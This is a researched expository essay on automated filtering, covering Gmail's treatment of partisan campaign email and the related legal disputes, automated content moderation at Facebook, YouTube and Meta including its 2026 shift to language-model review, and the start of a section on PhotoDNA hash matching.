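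Senders have more information than they had under AOL. A rejected message comes back with a code and a reason, and Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* show a domain's owner its spam rate. Google also offers a form of appeal called mitigation, which its *Sender Contact Form* describes as temporarily disabling the signals behind an undesirable spam classification. Only bulk senders who meet every requirement can ask for it. A sender over the 0.3% limit must first keep its spam rate below that limit for seven days, even if it believes the complaints are unfair.

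### What 102 test accounts received in 2020

The most detailed evidence of a partisan gap comes from *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022), a study by computer scientists at North Carolina State University. They opened 102 email accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed them up for mail from both presidential candidates and from Senate and House campaigns, with 234 subscriptions in all. They collected 318,108 emails between 1 July and 30 November 2020. The researchers also varied the age, ethnicity and gender of the invented account holders, which made no difference to the filtering.

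In the 66 accounts the researchers left alone, Gmail sent 8.2% of Democratic mail and 67.6% of Republican mail to spam. Outlook sent most mail from both parties to spam, but more from Democrats (95.8%) than from Republicans (75.4%). Yahoo also sent more Democratic mail to spam, by about 14 percentage points.

Iqbal and colleagues used the remaining accounts to imitate three ways of handling mail. In one group they opened every message daily, which changed almost nothing. In a second group they moved everything in the inbox to the spam folder every five days, and in a third they moved everything in the spam folder to the inbox. Gmail's filtering changed substantially in the second and third groups.

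| Gmail accounts | Democratic mail in spam | Republican mail in spam | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 8.2% | 67.6% | 59.4 |
| After five rounds of moving inbox mail to spam | 54.2% | 83.9% | 29.7 |
| After five rounds of moving spam to the inbox | 0% | 5.3% | 5.3 |

Iqbal and colleagues describe both changes as a reduction in bias. In the first case, the gap halved mainly because Gmail sent more than six times as much Democratic mail to spam as before, which would not help users who wanted mail from both parties. In the second, a Gmail user who moved campaign mail out of the spam folder a few times then received nearly all of it in the inbox, from either party. On Outlook, doing the same cut the share in spam by only about 5 percentage points for Democrats and 8 for Republicans.

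Gmail had the widest partisan gap, but its users could also overrule the filter most easily. Outlook did worse than Gmail on the third test for a gatekeeper, whether anyone can override the decision in time, yet the political fight has been almost entirely about Gmail. Iqbal and colleagues stress that the override has a weakness, because people rarely open their spam folders and an undecided voter has little reason to look there for campaign mail.

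### Why the gap does not show intent

Iqbal and colleagues wrote that they had no reason to believe the companies had created the gaps deliberately, but they concluded from a second analysis that a sender's political affiliation appeared to play some role. Because the parties might write different kinds of email, they compared how each service treated similar Republican and Democratic messages. They matched the messages with a standard method called propensity score matching, which uses a statistical model to estimate, from a message's features, how likely it is to come from one party. They then paired messages from opposite parties that had nearly equal estimates. One analysis used ten surface traits, such as length, capital letters, links and images, and six others used words typical of particular topics. On Gmail the gap stayed above 40 points in every set of pairs.

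The matching compared the content of messages but not how many people had complained about the sender, how many spam traps it had hit or where it had got its mailing list. Iqbal and colleagues considered one trait of the sender, the address of the sending server, but left it out because over 80% of each party's mail went through four large marketing companies. That was reasonable for server addresses, but Gmail also takes the sender's domain into account. Two nearly identical appeals could therefore be matched even if they came from committees with very different complaint records.

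Axios' *Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails* (2022) reported a related objection from Google. The company denied that political affiliation affects how Gmail classifies mail, and said the study did not adequately account for the main factor in the filter, how users had treated mail in the past. The test accounts were new, so Gmail could draw only on what it had learned from other users. If many of them had reported Republican appeals as spam, Gmail would treat those appeals as spam in a new account too. Iqbal and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, and one of their findings is consistent with it. In weeks when a party sent more mail, Gmail put a larger share of it in spam, and the correlation was almost the same for Democrats (0.45) as for Republicans (0.44).

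Email volume alone cannot explain the difference in spam rates between the parties. Before the 2024 election, the review site EmailTooltester ran a smaller test in which the average Democratic candidate sent 6.8 times as many emails as the average Republican. Gmail still sent only 4.7% of Democratic mail to spam, compared with 10.6% of Republican mail. The gap of about 6 points was far smaller than in 2020, but the two tests used different accounts and candidates, so they cannot be used to measure how much the filter itself had changed.

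### WinRed and the spam traps

The dispute resumed in August 2025, this time over donation links. Republican campaigns take most of their online donations through the platform WinRed, and Democrats use ActBlue. On 13 August the New York Post reported that Gmail was flagging messages with WinRed links as suspicious and sending them to spam, citing a memo by Targeted Victory, a consultancy that works for Republican campaigns. On 28 August Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He warned that partisan treatment of comparable messages might break the law against unfair or deceptive practices.

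Krebs on Security asked professional spam trackers about the accusation. Koli-Lõks, an Estonian company that monitors large numbers of spam traps, found that WinRed's emails hit them far more often than ActBlue's. Its graph showed a nearly fourfold jump in WinRed's hits in the last week of July. The Washington Examiner's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations*, an opinion piece critical of Google, describes this jump as four times ActBlue's rate. Raymond Dijkxhoorn, who runs the blocklist SURBL, had similar figures from his own traps. He said SURBL considered only whether mail landed in traps, not its content. When WinRed asked why SURBL had marked some of its assets as a risk, he suggested likely causes, and by his account the only reply was "You are interfering with U.S. elections".

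Trap hits increase with the amount of mail, so a platform whose customers send more will hit more traps even if its lists are no worse. Many of Koli-Lõks's traps are also in old .com, .org and .net domains that once had real users, some of whom may have signed up for mail years ago. Neither point fully excuses WinRed, because an up-to-date list of people who asked for the mail should hit hardly any traps at any volume. Data from two separate trap networks, neither of them Google's, also showed WinRed to be the worse platform. Krebs on Security weakened its case by calling the 2022 study debunked and the work of political consultants. The study's measurements are sound, whether or not its explanation for them is right.

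The traps do not show which campaigns were at fault. Many committees raise money through WinRed and link to the same site, so the worst committees' conduct can count against all of them. In March 2026, for example, Inbox.GOP, a Republican project that tests where campaign mail lands, complained that Gmail had labelled an email from the party's Senate committee as dangerous. According to the warning reproduced by Townhall, the email linked to a site that had previously hosted phishing pages. Inbox.GOP called on email platforms to "white-label" links, which means putting them under each sender's own name. Twenty years earlier, SPEWS had similarly blocked companies for a neighbour's conduct.

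### How much money went missing

The Republican national committees told Fox News that Gmail had cost their candidates more than $2 billion since 2019, an estimate based on the North Carolina study. But the study covered five months of 2020, and its 67.6% spam rate for Republican mail came from accounts that nobody used. People who give money to a campaign tend to read its mail, and some of them move it out of the spam folder. In the study, once messages had been moved out of spam, Gmail filed only about 5% of Republican mail there. The 67.6% rate is therefore weak evidence of what happened to the mail of likely donors.

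In July 2026, Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell published a lower estimate of 142,126 missing first-time donations, worth $117 million. If the two numbers describe the same gifts, the average is about $823, a lot for a first gift in answer to an email. A shortfall can also arise without any error by the filter. Gmail may have hidden mail that people wanted, or it may have hidden mail from committees that had bought addresses and annoyed their owners. Assigning the loss to Gmail would require knowing how much the same committees would have raised if they had written only to people who signed up.

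The *Washington Examiner* piece makes a better argument that does not depend on any such figure. The argument is that even if the filters work as they should, a few companies hold unaccountable power over political communication, and the people who depend on those companies have little leverage.

### Two complaints and the good-faith rule

Republican committees took the study to the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law. They wrote in their complaint that the answer to the question of bias was "a resounding 'yes,'" and argued that Gmail had in effect made an illegal contribution to the Democrats by filtering Republican mail more heavily. Google replied that its filters served only commercial purposes and applied the same criteria to all bulk senders. The commission dismissed the complaint. By the committees' reasoning, Outlook and Yahoo would have been contributing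 to the Republicans.

In 2022 the Republican National Committee (RNC) also sued Google, accusing it of throttling the party's mail because of its views. Federal judge Daniel Calabretta dismissed the case, calling the claims "pure speculation" and finding no facts from which to infer animus or a lack of good faith. According to CaptainDNS, the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal on 16 January 2026.

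Good faith matters because Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Act protects an online service from liability for restricting, voluntarily and in good faith, material it considers objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material. Spamhaus never got to argue this immunity. Another part of the same provision protects companies that give others the technical means to filter. Because the service decides what is objectionable, a sender who wants to overcome the first protection has to show bad faith. Any evidence of that would be in internal messages, design choices and test results that only the company holds, and a sender can usually demand them only after a judge has let the case go ahead. Counting which emails land in which folder, however carefully, cannot replace that evidence, as the North Carolina study makes clear.

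This protects honest filtering well. Without it, any bulk mailer with a lawyer could make a provider justify each decision in court, and e360's five years of litigation against Spamhaus show how long that can take. But it would also make a provider that did favour a party hard to catch. The FTC's letter relies instead on consumer law. Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, called it posturing, arguing that the First Amendment forbids the government to police political bias in a private company's editorial decisions.

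### The 2022 pilot

Google has tried twice to keep its spam filter out of the political dispute. Before the 2022 midterm elections, it asked the Federal Election Commission whether it could exempt campaign mail from ordinary spam detection without making an illegal contribution, and the commission said it could. According to Word to the Wise's *Gmail Program for Election Mail* (2022), only candidates' committees, party committees and leadership PACs (funds that politicians run to support other candidates) could join the program.

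In the pilot, a participant's first message came with a prompt asking the recipient whether to keep receiving that sender's mail. Android Central's *Gmail starts pilot program to exempt political emails from spam filter* quotes the commission as saying that the messages would continue "unless a user opts out". The spam filter had instead assumed that people who said nothing did not want the mail.

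Google's *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation* dates the pilot from 13 September 2022 to 31 January 2023. Participants had to publish a DMARC instruction telling providers to quarantine or reject all mail that failed the checks, whereas ordinary bulk senders may publish one that asks for no action. The pilot was much less strict about complaints. Lantz (2022), in *Gmail Political Pilot Program*, quoted rules that set the limit at 5%. More than 100 committees from both parties took part, but Google said the RNC did not sign up.

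### Whether verified campaigns bypass the filter

In August 2026 Google announced a successor to the pilot, the Gmail Verified Sender Program, on a help page. It opened on 8 September, eight weeks before the midterms, to state and local committees as well as federal ones. Campaign Verify, a non-profit, checks each committee's identity and that it controls its domain. Committees must authenticate their mail and keep their spam rate, averaged over 14 days, below 0.3%. The pilot's limit was about 17 times as high. Google can suspend a violator for seven days or expel it.

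Campaigns & Elections' *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* and the New York Times both treated the change as an exemption. Cocito (2026), in *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, a guide from NGP VAN, which supplies software to Democratic campaigns, told customers that the scheme was not an allowlist and did not bypass the filter. Google's own page does not fully support either reading. It says the scheme will help committees "reliably deliver policy-compliant and non-abusive messages", but does not promise that their mail will reach the inbox. It also warns that a suspended committee's mail becomes subject to Gmail's standard spam filtering, a rule that Cocito repeats, and this implies that verified mail is otherwise treated differently. Mailgun's *Verified, not invited* draws the same inference and notes that Google never explains the difference. Google had been explicit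 about it in 2022. Verified campaigns therefore do get special treatment, but they keep it only while few recipients complain.

Senders disagreed about what the rules required. CaptainDNS quoted Google's instruction that a committee must not share its server address with other senders, which would exclude small campaigns that use a common mailing service. Spam Resource (2026) understood that Google had since clarified that committees did not need their own address.

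Democratic strategists disliked the scheme most. Kenneth Pennington called it a "VIP lane", and others feared it would help "scam PACs", which spend little of what they raise on campaigns. Republican fundraisers mostly welcomed it. One, Amanda Elliott, saw it as a chance to find out whether Republican mail went to spam because of its politics or because of poor sending practices.

The scheme could help show whether Gmail's filter has been hiding mail that people want. If it has, spam complaints about a verified committee should stay low once its mail reaches more inboxes. If the committee's mailing list is bad, more people will see the mail and report it, and the committee will soon be suspended. The evidence would still be partial, since careless committees are less likely to enrol.

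Opponents could also try to exploit the complaint limit. A reader commenting on the Krebs on Security article wondered whether people could sign up for a campaign they disliked and report everything it sent. On a list of 100,000, about 300 people reporting every message would bring the complaint rate to 0.3%, if Google counted their complaints like anyone else's.

Committees can also exploit the averaging. With a simple average of daily rates, a committee that ran at 0.1% for ten days could run at 0.7% for the next four and still average 0.27%. Google says it can expel a committee at once for an egregious violation. Otherwise, a campaign that sends its list too much mail in the last days before the vote loses little from a seven-day suspension that begins after the polls close.

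## Automated moderation of posts at Facebook and YouTube

When software at Facebook or YouTube removes a post or video, the audience has nowhere to look for it and usually doesn't know it existed. By contrast, a campaign's appeal that Gmail wrongly filters as spam stays in a folder the recipient can open. The removal software began as protection against spammers and thieves, and few people objected to that use.

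### What Facebook built against spam

*Facebook Immune System*, a 2011 paper by the Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla, described software that checked everything users did on the site, including what they read. The software ran 25 billion checks a day and up to 650,000 a second. A check had to finish within 50 milliseconds if a user was waiting for the result. According to a press report carried by the Australian broadcaster SBS, 30 people oversaw the system, which could act without consulting them.

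The system combined classifiers' scores with rules that staff wrote by hand. One rule sent a private message containing a link to the recipient's spam folder if the score from a classifier named "fakers" was above 0.41 and the score from another named "bad_urls" was above 0.74. Other rules could block an action, ask users to prove who they were, or disable an account. People whom software flagged for sharing child abuse images later had their accounts disabled too.

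The scores depended on features, which were measurable facts about an action, such as the worst spam rating of any website a message linked to, or the number of pages that sender and receiver had both liked. Engineers could write and load new features while the system was running. Running counts let the classifiers take earlier behaviour into account. The count of how often a link had appeared in the past hour updated within 15 milliseconds, while the count of different people who had posted it took up to a day to update.

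Stein and colleagues wanted this speed because their opponents adapted. Phishers, who steal passwords with fake login pages, at first sent messages with predictable subject lines from hijacked accounts. When Facebook filtered those, they broke up the text with punctuation and images. Facebook then used users' spam reports and the internet addresses the messages came from, which forced the phishers to route their traffic through networks of other people's computers. The engineers preferred features that were hard to change, and the same difficulty limits the adversary in Dalvi and colleagues' game. They also hid their responses by leaving a suspected phisher's sent messages visible to him but not to his targets.

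They put speed ahead of accuracy, on the principle that "done is often better than perfect". In their example, a 2% false positive rate today on an attack that affects 1,000 users is better than a 1% rate tomorrow, when the attack has reached 100,000. If the percentages apply to the affected users, acting today would wrongly flag 20 people, and waiting until tomorrow would wrongly flag 1,000. The reasoning seems sound for an attack that doubles every few hours.

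The engineers could also check whether the classifiers were right. A rule could exempt a small group of users, and the engineers could then see whether those users rejected the friend requests that the classifier had labelled unwanted. Their working definition of spam was whatever the receiver had not asked for and did not want, so they judged the classifier by the receiver's reaction. They conceded that a message could be normal in one culture and a nuisance in another, and that classifiers needed adjusting by region.

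The paper discussed misinformation only briefly, in connection with chain letters. These had at times reached 1% to 5% of all communication on the site within minutes and could bury urgent news. The engineers thought the best long-term solution was to educate the people who passed them on.

### Hate speech, extremism and false claims

The people who receive a post cannot settle whether it is hate speech, because they may welcome it and the people it attacks may never see it. A company that wants to classify such posts has to write its own definition, pay people to label examples by that definition, and train a model on the labels. The model then learns the company's definition as the labellers understood it.

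A platform might automatically remove posts that a hate speech model scores above 0.99 and send those between 0.8 and 0.99 to a person, according to TSPA, the trust and safety industry's professional association. The association says such a model can misclassify posts that discuss hate speech because they share many words with posts that express it. People often targeted by hate speech are more likely to write about it, so these errors affect them more.

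Facebook and YouTube nevertheless extended automation to these subjects and advertised it. By Facebook's own figures, its software found about 24% of the hate speech it removed in late 2017 before any user reported it, and about 95% by mid-2020. Columbia Journalism Review recalled that Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, had boasted of more than 90% for terrorist content. These percentages measure how early the software acted, so posts removed by mistake count towards them as much as correct removals do.

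For false claims, Facebook relied more on applying human fact-checkers' judgments to many posts. In April 2020 it put warnings on about 50 million posts about COVID-19, based on around 7,500 articles by outside fact-checkers. That is an average of more than 6,000 posts per article, so one wrong fact-check, or one bad match between an article and a post, could mislabel thousands of posts.

### War footage that looked like propaganda, 2017

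In June 2017 Google announced that it would use machine learning to find extremist videos on YouTube. In August YouTube said in *An update on our commitment to fight terror content online* that the software had more than doubled the number of videos removed for violent extremism, and that over 75% of the past month's removals had come before any person flagged the video.

Kayyali and Althaibani's *Vital Human Rights Evidence in Syria is Disappearing from YouTube* describes how Syrian activists were losing their archives. They wrote it for WITNESS, a group that helps people document abuses on video, whose partners had begun reporting removals in July. The Violations Documentation Center, which Syrian human rights advocates founded in 2011, lost a channel of more than 32,000 videos. Human Rights Watch had used the centre's records to investigate chemical attacks on Aleppo.

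Middle East Eye's *YouTube AI deletes war crime videos as 'extremist material'* reported that Orient News, a Syrian opposition outlet, appeared to have lost its whole account. YouTube also took down footage of air strikes posted by Airwars, a group that monitors them, although copies of some of the videos stayed up on a US Central Command page. Benton Institute's *Erasing History* gives a rough estimate of 900 Syria-related channels removed within a few days, from a site that held about 4 million videos of the war.

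Much of the error arose because the same film can be propaganda on one channel and evidence on another. Groups like the Violations Documentation Center, for example, collect extremists' own recordings as evidence. The difference lies in who posted the film and why, and a classifier that looks mainly for violent images and flags will miss it. Penalties then made the mistakes worse. Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative site Bellingcat, said in ITPro's *YouTube wrongly removes Syria conflict videos* that a few wrongly flagged videos could lead YouTube to delete an entire channel.

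It is unclear whether anyone at YouTube reviewed the Syrian footage before it was removed. Middle East Eye described a program that could spot and flag videos without human involvement. YouTube later said, in *An update on our commitment to fight violent extremist content online*, that the software flagged videos and escalated them for human review. Human review would be no more reassuring, because the reviewers would have approved the removal. A reviewer who sees a mutilated body in a queue labelled extremism has little reason to ask whether the uploader is a war crimes investigator.

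YouTube took weeks to restore material, and did not restore all of it. The Violations Documentation Center regained access to its channel with help from the Syrian Archive, an organisation that preserves such videos, but the public still couldn't see the channel when Kayyali and Althaibani wrote. On 7 September, Impunity Watch's *SJAC Update* (2017) noted that YouTube had restored some channels after complaints, but that many significant videos were still missing. Groups with contacts at the company or in the press got their archives back sooner. Some activists had no other copy of their videos. On 15 August, the International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant, based mostly on videos and social media posts, over killings in Libya, so losing a video could also prevent a prosecution.

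### The COVID-19 spam error, March 2020

On 17 March 2020, users found that Facebook was removing posts as spam when they linked to ordinary news stories about the coronavirus. The stories came from established publishers, including The Atlantic and BuzzFeed. Facebook had just said it would send its contract reviewers home because of the pandemic. Alex Stamos, its former head of security, guessed that an anti-spam rule was malfunctioning and that machine learning with less human oversight might be to blame.

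Guy Rosen, the Facebook executive in charge of this work, confirmed a bug in an anti-spam system that removed links to abusive websites, and said it was unrelated to the reviewers' absence. The bug had taken down posts on many subjects besides the pandemic. Within about a day, Rosen said that Facebook had restored all the posts. His explanation fits the design of the Immune System, which had been blocking links without human approval for nine years. The error would probably have happened even if the reviewers had been at work.

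The mistake ended quickly partly because it was so widespread. A bad rule about links affects everyone who posts one, so thousands of people, including journalists, saw the same fault on the same afternoon. They did not need to argue that any particular post was legitimate. TSPA describes a similar case from March 2021, when Twitter suspended people for up to 12 hours for using the word "Memphis". Such errors do a lot of damage in a few hours and then stop. The Syrian activists had a harder task because they had to persuade YouTube, one channel at a time, that the classifier had misclassified them.

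### When the reviewers went home

The companies' published figures for 2020 show how much moderation had depended on human reviewers. YouTube said that with fewer reviewers it had to choose between removing too little and removing too much, and it chose to remove too much. It took down 11.4 million videos between April and June, up from 6.1 million in the previous three months. It knowingly accepted lower accuracy in the areas it considered most sensitive, violent extremism and child safety. To limit the harm, it generally did not penalize channels for videos that no person had reviewed.

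| YouTube, 2020 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
| Videos restored on appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of the removals, and people appeal most often when they think they are right, so these figures do not give YouTube's overall error rate. Some uploaders who did not appeal were spammers with no grounds to do so, and others had presumably given up, like the people in Lageson's study of background checks. The doubling of the success rate of appeals is still strong evidence that accuracy fell. YouTube began to bring back human reviewers in the autumn.

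While its reviewers were absent, Facebook removed more hate speech, which its software could act on alone. It acted on 22.5 million pieces from April to June, up from 9.6 million in the previous quarter, and credited the extension of its software to more languages. Its removals of posts about suicide and self-injury fell from 1.7 million to about 911,000, because that work relied heavily on people to identify the posts. Facebook also said that it couldn't always offer an appeal, so its counts of appealed and restored posts fell. A reader who saw only those counts might have concluded that it was making fewer mistakes.

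### The breast cancer post

In October 2020, while this reduced system was in place, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image for "Pink October", the breast cancer awareness month. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them showing uncovered nipples. A classifier trained to detect nudity removed the post, although Facebook, which owns Instagram, explicitly allowed nipples in breast cancer awareness posts. The software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", written in Portuguese across the top of the image.

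The user appealed to Facebook without success, then turned to the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that Facebook had set up to make binding decisions on individual posts. The Board selected the case on 1 December, according to Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*. Facebook restored the post within days and asked the Board to drop the case because there was no longer a disagreement. The Board refused, as its *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* records. Facebook had learned of its mistake only because the Board had taken the case, and the campaign month had ended before the post was restored. The Board overturned the removal on 28 January 2021.

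Facebook also argued that the Board should consider only the outcome, not whether a machine or a person had removed the post. The Board thought the method mattered because Facebook's rules treat male and female nipples differently, so an inaccurate nudity classifier's errors mostly affect women. The Board recommended that Facebook tell users when software had made a decision, let them appeal nudity removals to a person, and regularly audit a representative sample of automated removals.

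Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, worked on the recommendation about reading text in images, as its *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* describes. It assessed whether it could guarantee a human appeal and declined to do so, according to a later Oversight Board decision that overturned the removal of another breast cancer awareness post. Meta says it has committed to implementing 80% of the Board's recommendations or exploring whether it can. Its refusal to guarantee human appeals shows that a commitment to explore a recommendation may lead to little change.

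### Whether to automate at all

In 2017 people uploaded more than 400 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or 576,000 hours a day. Watching all of it once would take 72,000 people working eight-hour shifts with no days off. User reports can reduce the number of reviewers needed, but they arrive after someone has seen the video. In March 2019 a gunman broadcast his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. The company removed 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, more than 1.2 million of them during upload, which human reviewers could not have done.

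Automation can also protect human reviewers, because software that removes copies of a video of a killing spares them from watching it again. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators, some of whom had developed post-traumatic stress disorder from the material they watched. Much of this work goes to contractors in poorer countries, including Sama in Kenya, which critics have called a sweatshop. The Oversight Board largely agreed with the argument for automation. It called automated detection essential and thought that child abuse images and intimate pictures shared without consent might need swift automatic removal.

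In *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020), Tarleton Gillespie, who studies platforms, questioned companies' claim that their size makes automation inevitable. He argued that companies chose to grow, and that if a service is too large to moderate with human judgment, that could be a reason to limit its growth. He also warned that a low average error rate can hide errors that fall repeatedly on the same groups. He suggested that software might handle most of the plain cases and leave contested ones to people.

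The point about averages fits the evidence from Syria and Brazil. The point about growth is harder to act on, because Facebook already has billions of users, and many would object to being shut out to make moderation easier. His division of labour is more practical, but it needs a system that can identify contested cases, and the nudity classifier's confidence score was high enough for the pink image to be removed without human review.

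In *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020), Robert Gorwa, Reuben Binns and Christian Katzenbach accepted that public expectations had made some automation necessary. But they argued that even well-tuned systems could make moderation harder to understand and audit, and questions of fairness harder to resolve. They also argued that such systems could hide that decisions about speech are political by making them look technical.

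Human moderation was already secretive, and software at least applies one rule at a time and can record every decision. A company could use that record to test its system on a random sample and publish the result, as the Oversight Board recommended. But outsiders cannot draw the sample, and the company decides which answers count as correct. When Facebook asked the Board to ignore its enforcement method, it reduced a question about how women's bodies should be treated to a single error that it had already fixed. This is an example of what worried Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach.

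### Meta turns its filters down

On 7 January 2025 Meta conceded much of the criticism about errors, though for its own reasons. *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (Zuckerberg, 2025) presented the change in moderation policy as a return to free expression after years in which governments and the press had pushed for more censorship. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, said the same day that in December 2024 Meta had removed millions of pieces of content every day, less than 1% of what people posted, and that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes. Even if "millions" meant only two million, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes a day.

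Meta had been scanning automatically for every kind of violation, but it decided to limit this to illegal material and severe violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. It would act on lesser violations only after someone reported the post, and it would raise the thresholds for removal. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would catch fewer bad posts as a result. At the same time the company loosened some of its rules, including those on immigration and gender, and replaced its American fact-checking programme with notes written by users.

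EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused mistakes. It hoped Meta would apply the change to everyone, not just to contentious American politics, because reports that week had described heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the company had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a reduction of more than 75%. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave worldwide figures for precision, the share of Meta's removals that were correct.

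| Period | What Meta reported |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10% to 20% of removals may be mistakes |
| January to March 2025 | US mistakes halved |
| April to June 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% since the effort began |
| July to September 2025 | Worldwide precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram |
| October to December 2025 | Mistake rate steady, apart from a brief bug that more than doubled false positives |
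| End of June 2026 | Worldwide precision about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram |

The American and worldwide results measure different things. Suppose a filter removes 2,000 posts a day, 300 of them by mistake. If the company sets the filter to remove only 500, and its precision stays at 85%, it makes 75 mistakes, a cut of 75%. But 1,275 rule-breaking posts that the filter used to catch each day now stay up unless someone reports them. Social Media Today raised this possibility when the first results came out. The looser rules could also have contributed, since a post that Meta now permits no longer counts as a missed violation.

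Meta replied that prevalence, its measure of the share of views that were of violating content, stayed largely unchanged in early 2025. That is reasonable evidence against a large increase in violating posts. But because prevalence counts views, a cruel post about one schoolgirl that 40 classmates read will barely affect it. In the third quarter, Meta reported higher prevalence of nudity and graphic violence on Facebook and Instagram, and of bullying on Facebook. It attributed most of the rise to changes in how its reviewers labelled the samples. That may be true, but it also makes small changes in prevalence hard to interpret.

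The precision figures are more informative, and Meta deserves credit for publishing them. Roughly one removal in ten is still wrong. Meta also reports this as fewer than one mistaken removal per 1,000 pieces of content posted. Both figures are correct, and the second is much lower because Meta removes so little of what it hosts. The first is the relevant measure of the filter's reliability. Instagram's precision rose from above 87% to about 92%, which is a real improvement if Meta's sampling is sound.

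### Language models take over review

After turning down its older filters, Meta began replacing human reviewers with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), Meta said the new systems covered languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones had covered about 80 languages. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the new systems found more than twice as many violations as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta promised to switch only where the models had beaten its existing methods in every test, and said people would still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

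By June, language models had replaced people for about half of review requests, and Meta aimed to automate 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year, according to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*. Meta said the models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credited them with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from about 0.10% of views to between 0.07% and 0.08%. Part of that drop could come from a change in measurement, because Meta had said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that its next reports would also use AI to measure prevalence.

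A gain of 13% means 87 errors where people would have made 100, but the average gives little information about which users those errors affect. Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the systems struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size. Harrison Dupré (2026) also reported in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that, according to the employees, wrongly punished users now found it harder to get help. Employees who fear for their jobs have reason to be critical, but Meta could answer the complaint about languages by publishing its precision for each one.

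Automating appeals is riskier than automating the first decision. TSPA notes that platforms usually rely less on software for appeals and quality checks, because that is where they discover the software's mistakes. A model that misread an image once is likely to misread it again. The European Union's Digital Services Act forbids platforms to decide appeals by automated means alone. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that people who had lost Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake could often appeal only to more AI, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's promise in March.

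That autumn the errors also affected more influential users. On 17 October Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Trump, at the height of a national day of action. The account was invisible for about 90 minutes, and its administrators could not access it for several more hours. Meta first blamed an unusually high rate of posting, sharing or commenting, then said the next day that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. A successful protest can look like a spam attack to software of the kind that Stein and colleagues built, because both produce a burst of activity.

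In Brazil, the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva complained to the electoral court on 10 October that Meta was restricting his posts during his race against Flávio Bolsonaro. It also pointed out that Meta's automatic translation had turned a comment calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner into one calling him a future president. Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring either candidate. The electoral prosecutor's office replied that it thought this explanation was undermined by differences in the errors affecting each candidate. Bolsonaro's campaign then complained of unfair treatment too. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach had foreseen such disputes, in which a company gives a technical explanation for what its opponents see as a political act, and outsiders lack the records to tell which is right.

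The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta listed 17 measures in its filing, including human review within two hours whenever its software restricted a presidential campaign's advertising account. MIT had won a similar exemption from ORBS in the 1990s. Meta did not offer this review to the people in Constantin's report.

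## Scanning private photos for child abuse images

When Instagram wrongly suspended No Kings, the protesters lost an account for part of a day. Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies also search users' photos and messages for sexual images of children, and a false alarm can make a user the suspect in a police investigation.

### How PhotoDNA recognises a known image

Microsoft (2009) introduced PhotoDNA to find copies of photographs that investigators had already identified as showing child abuse. Its researchers had worked with Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, and the company gave the software to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child abuse images.

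PhotoDNA first converts a photo to a standard black-and-white format, as Microsoft explained in *Tackling Proliferation of Child Abuse Material with PhotoDNA* (2013). It then divides the photo into small squares and measures the shading of each one. These measurements form a digital fingerprint, or hash. In a process called hash matching, a company that uses PhotoDNA compares the hash of every uploaded photo with a list of hashes of confirmed abuse images, and the software flags the photo if two hashes are close enough. Older fingerprints such as MD5 change completely when one pixel changes, so trimming the edge of a picture defeats them, but resizing a photo or adjusting its colours barely alters PhotoDNA's measurements.

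PhotoDNA only finds near-copies of pictures that people have already judged. It contains no description of a child or of abuse. According to Microsoft, the software cannot identify a person or an object, and nobody can rebuild a picture from its hash.

Such a system rarely matches two different pictures. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gives a false positive rate of at most 1 in 50 billion, a figure from Farid's testimony to the US Congress. Little independent evidence supports this figure. According to *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, most evaluations were done by organisations that use the software and did not publish their evaluations.

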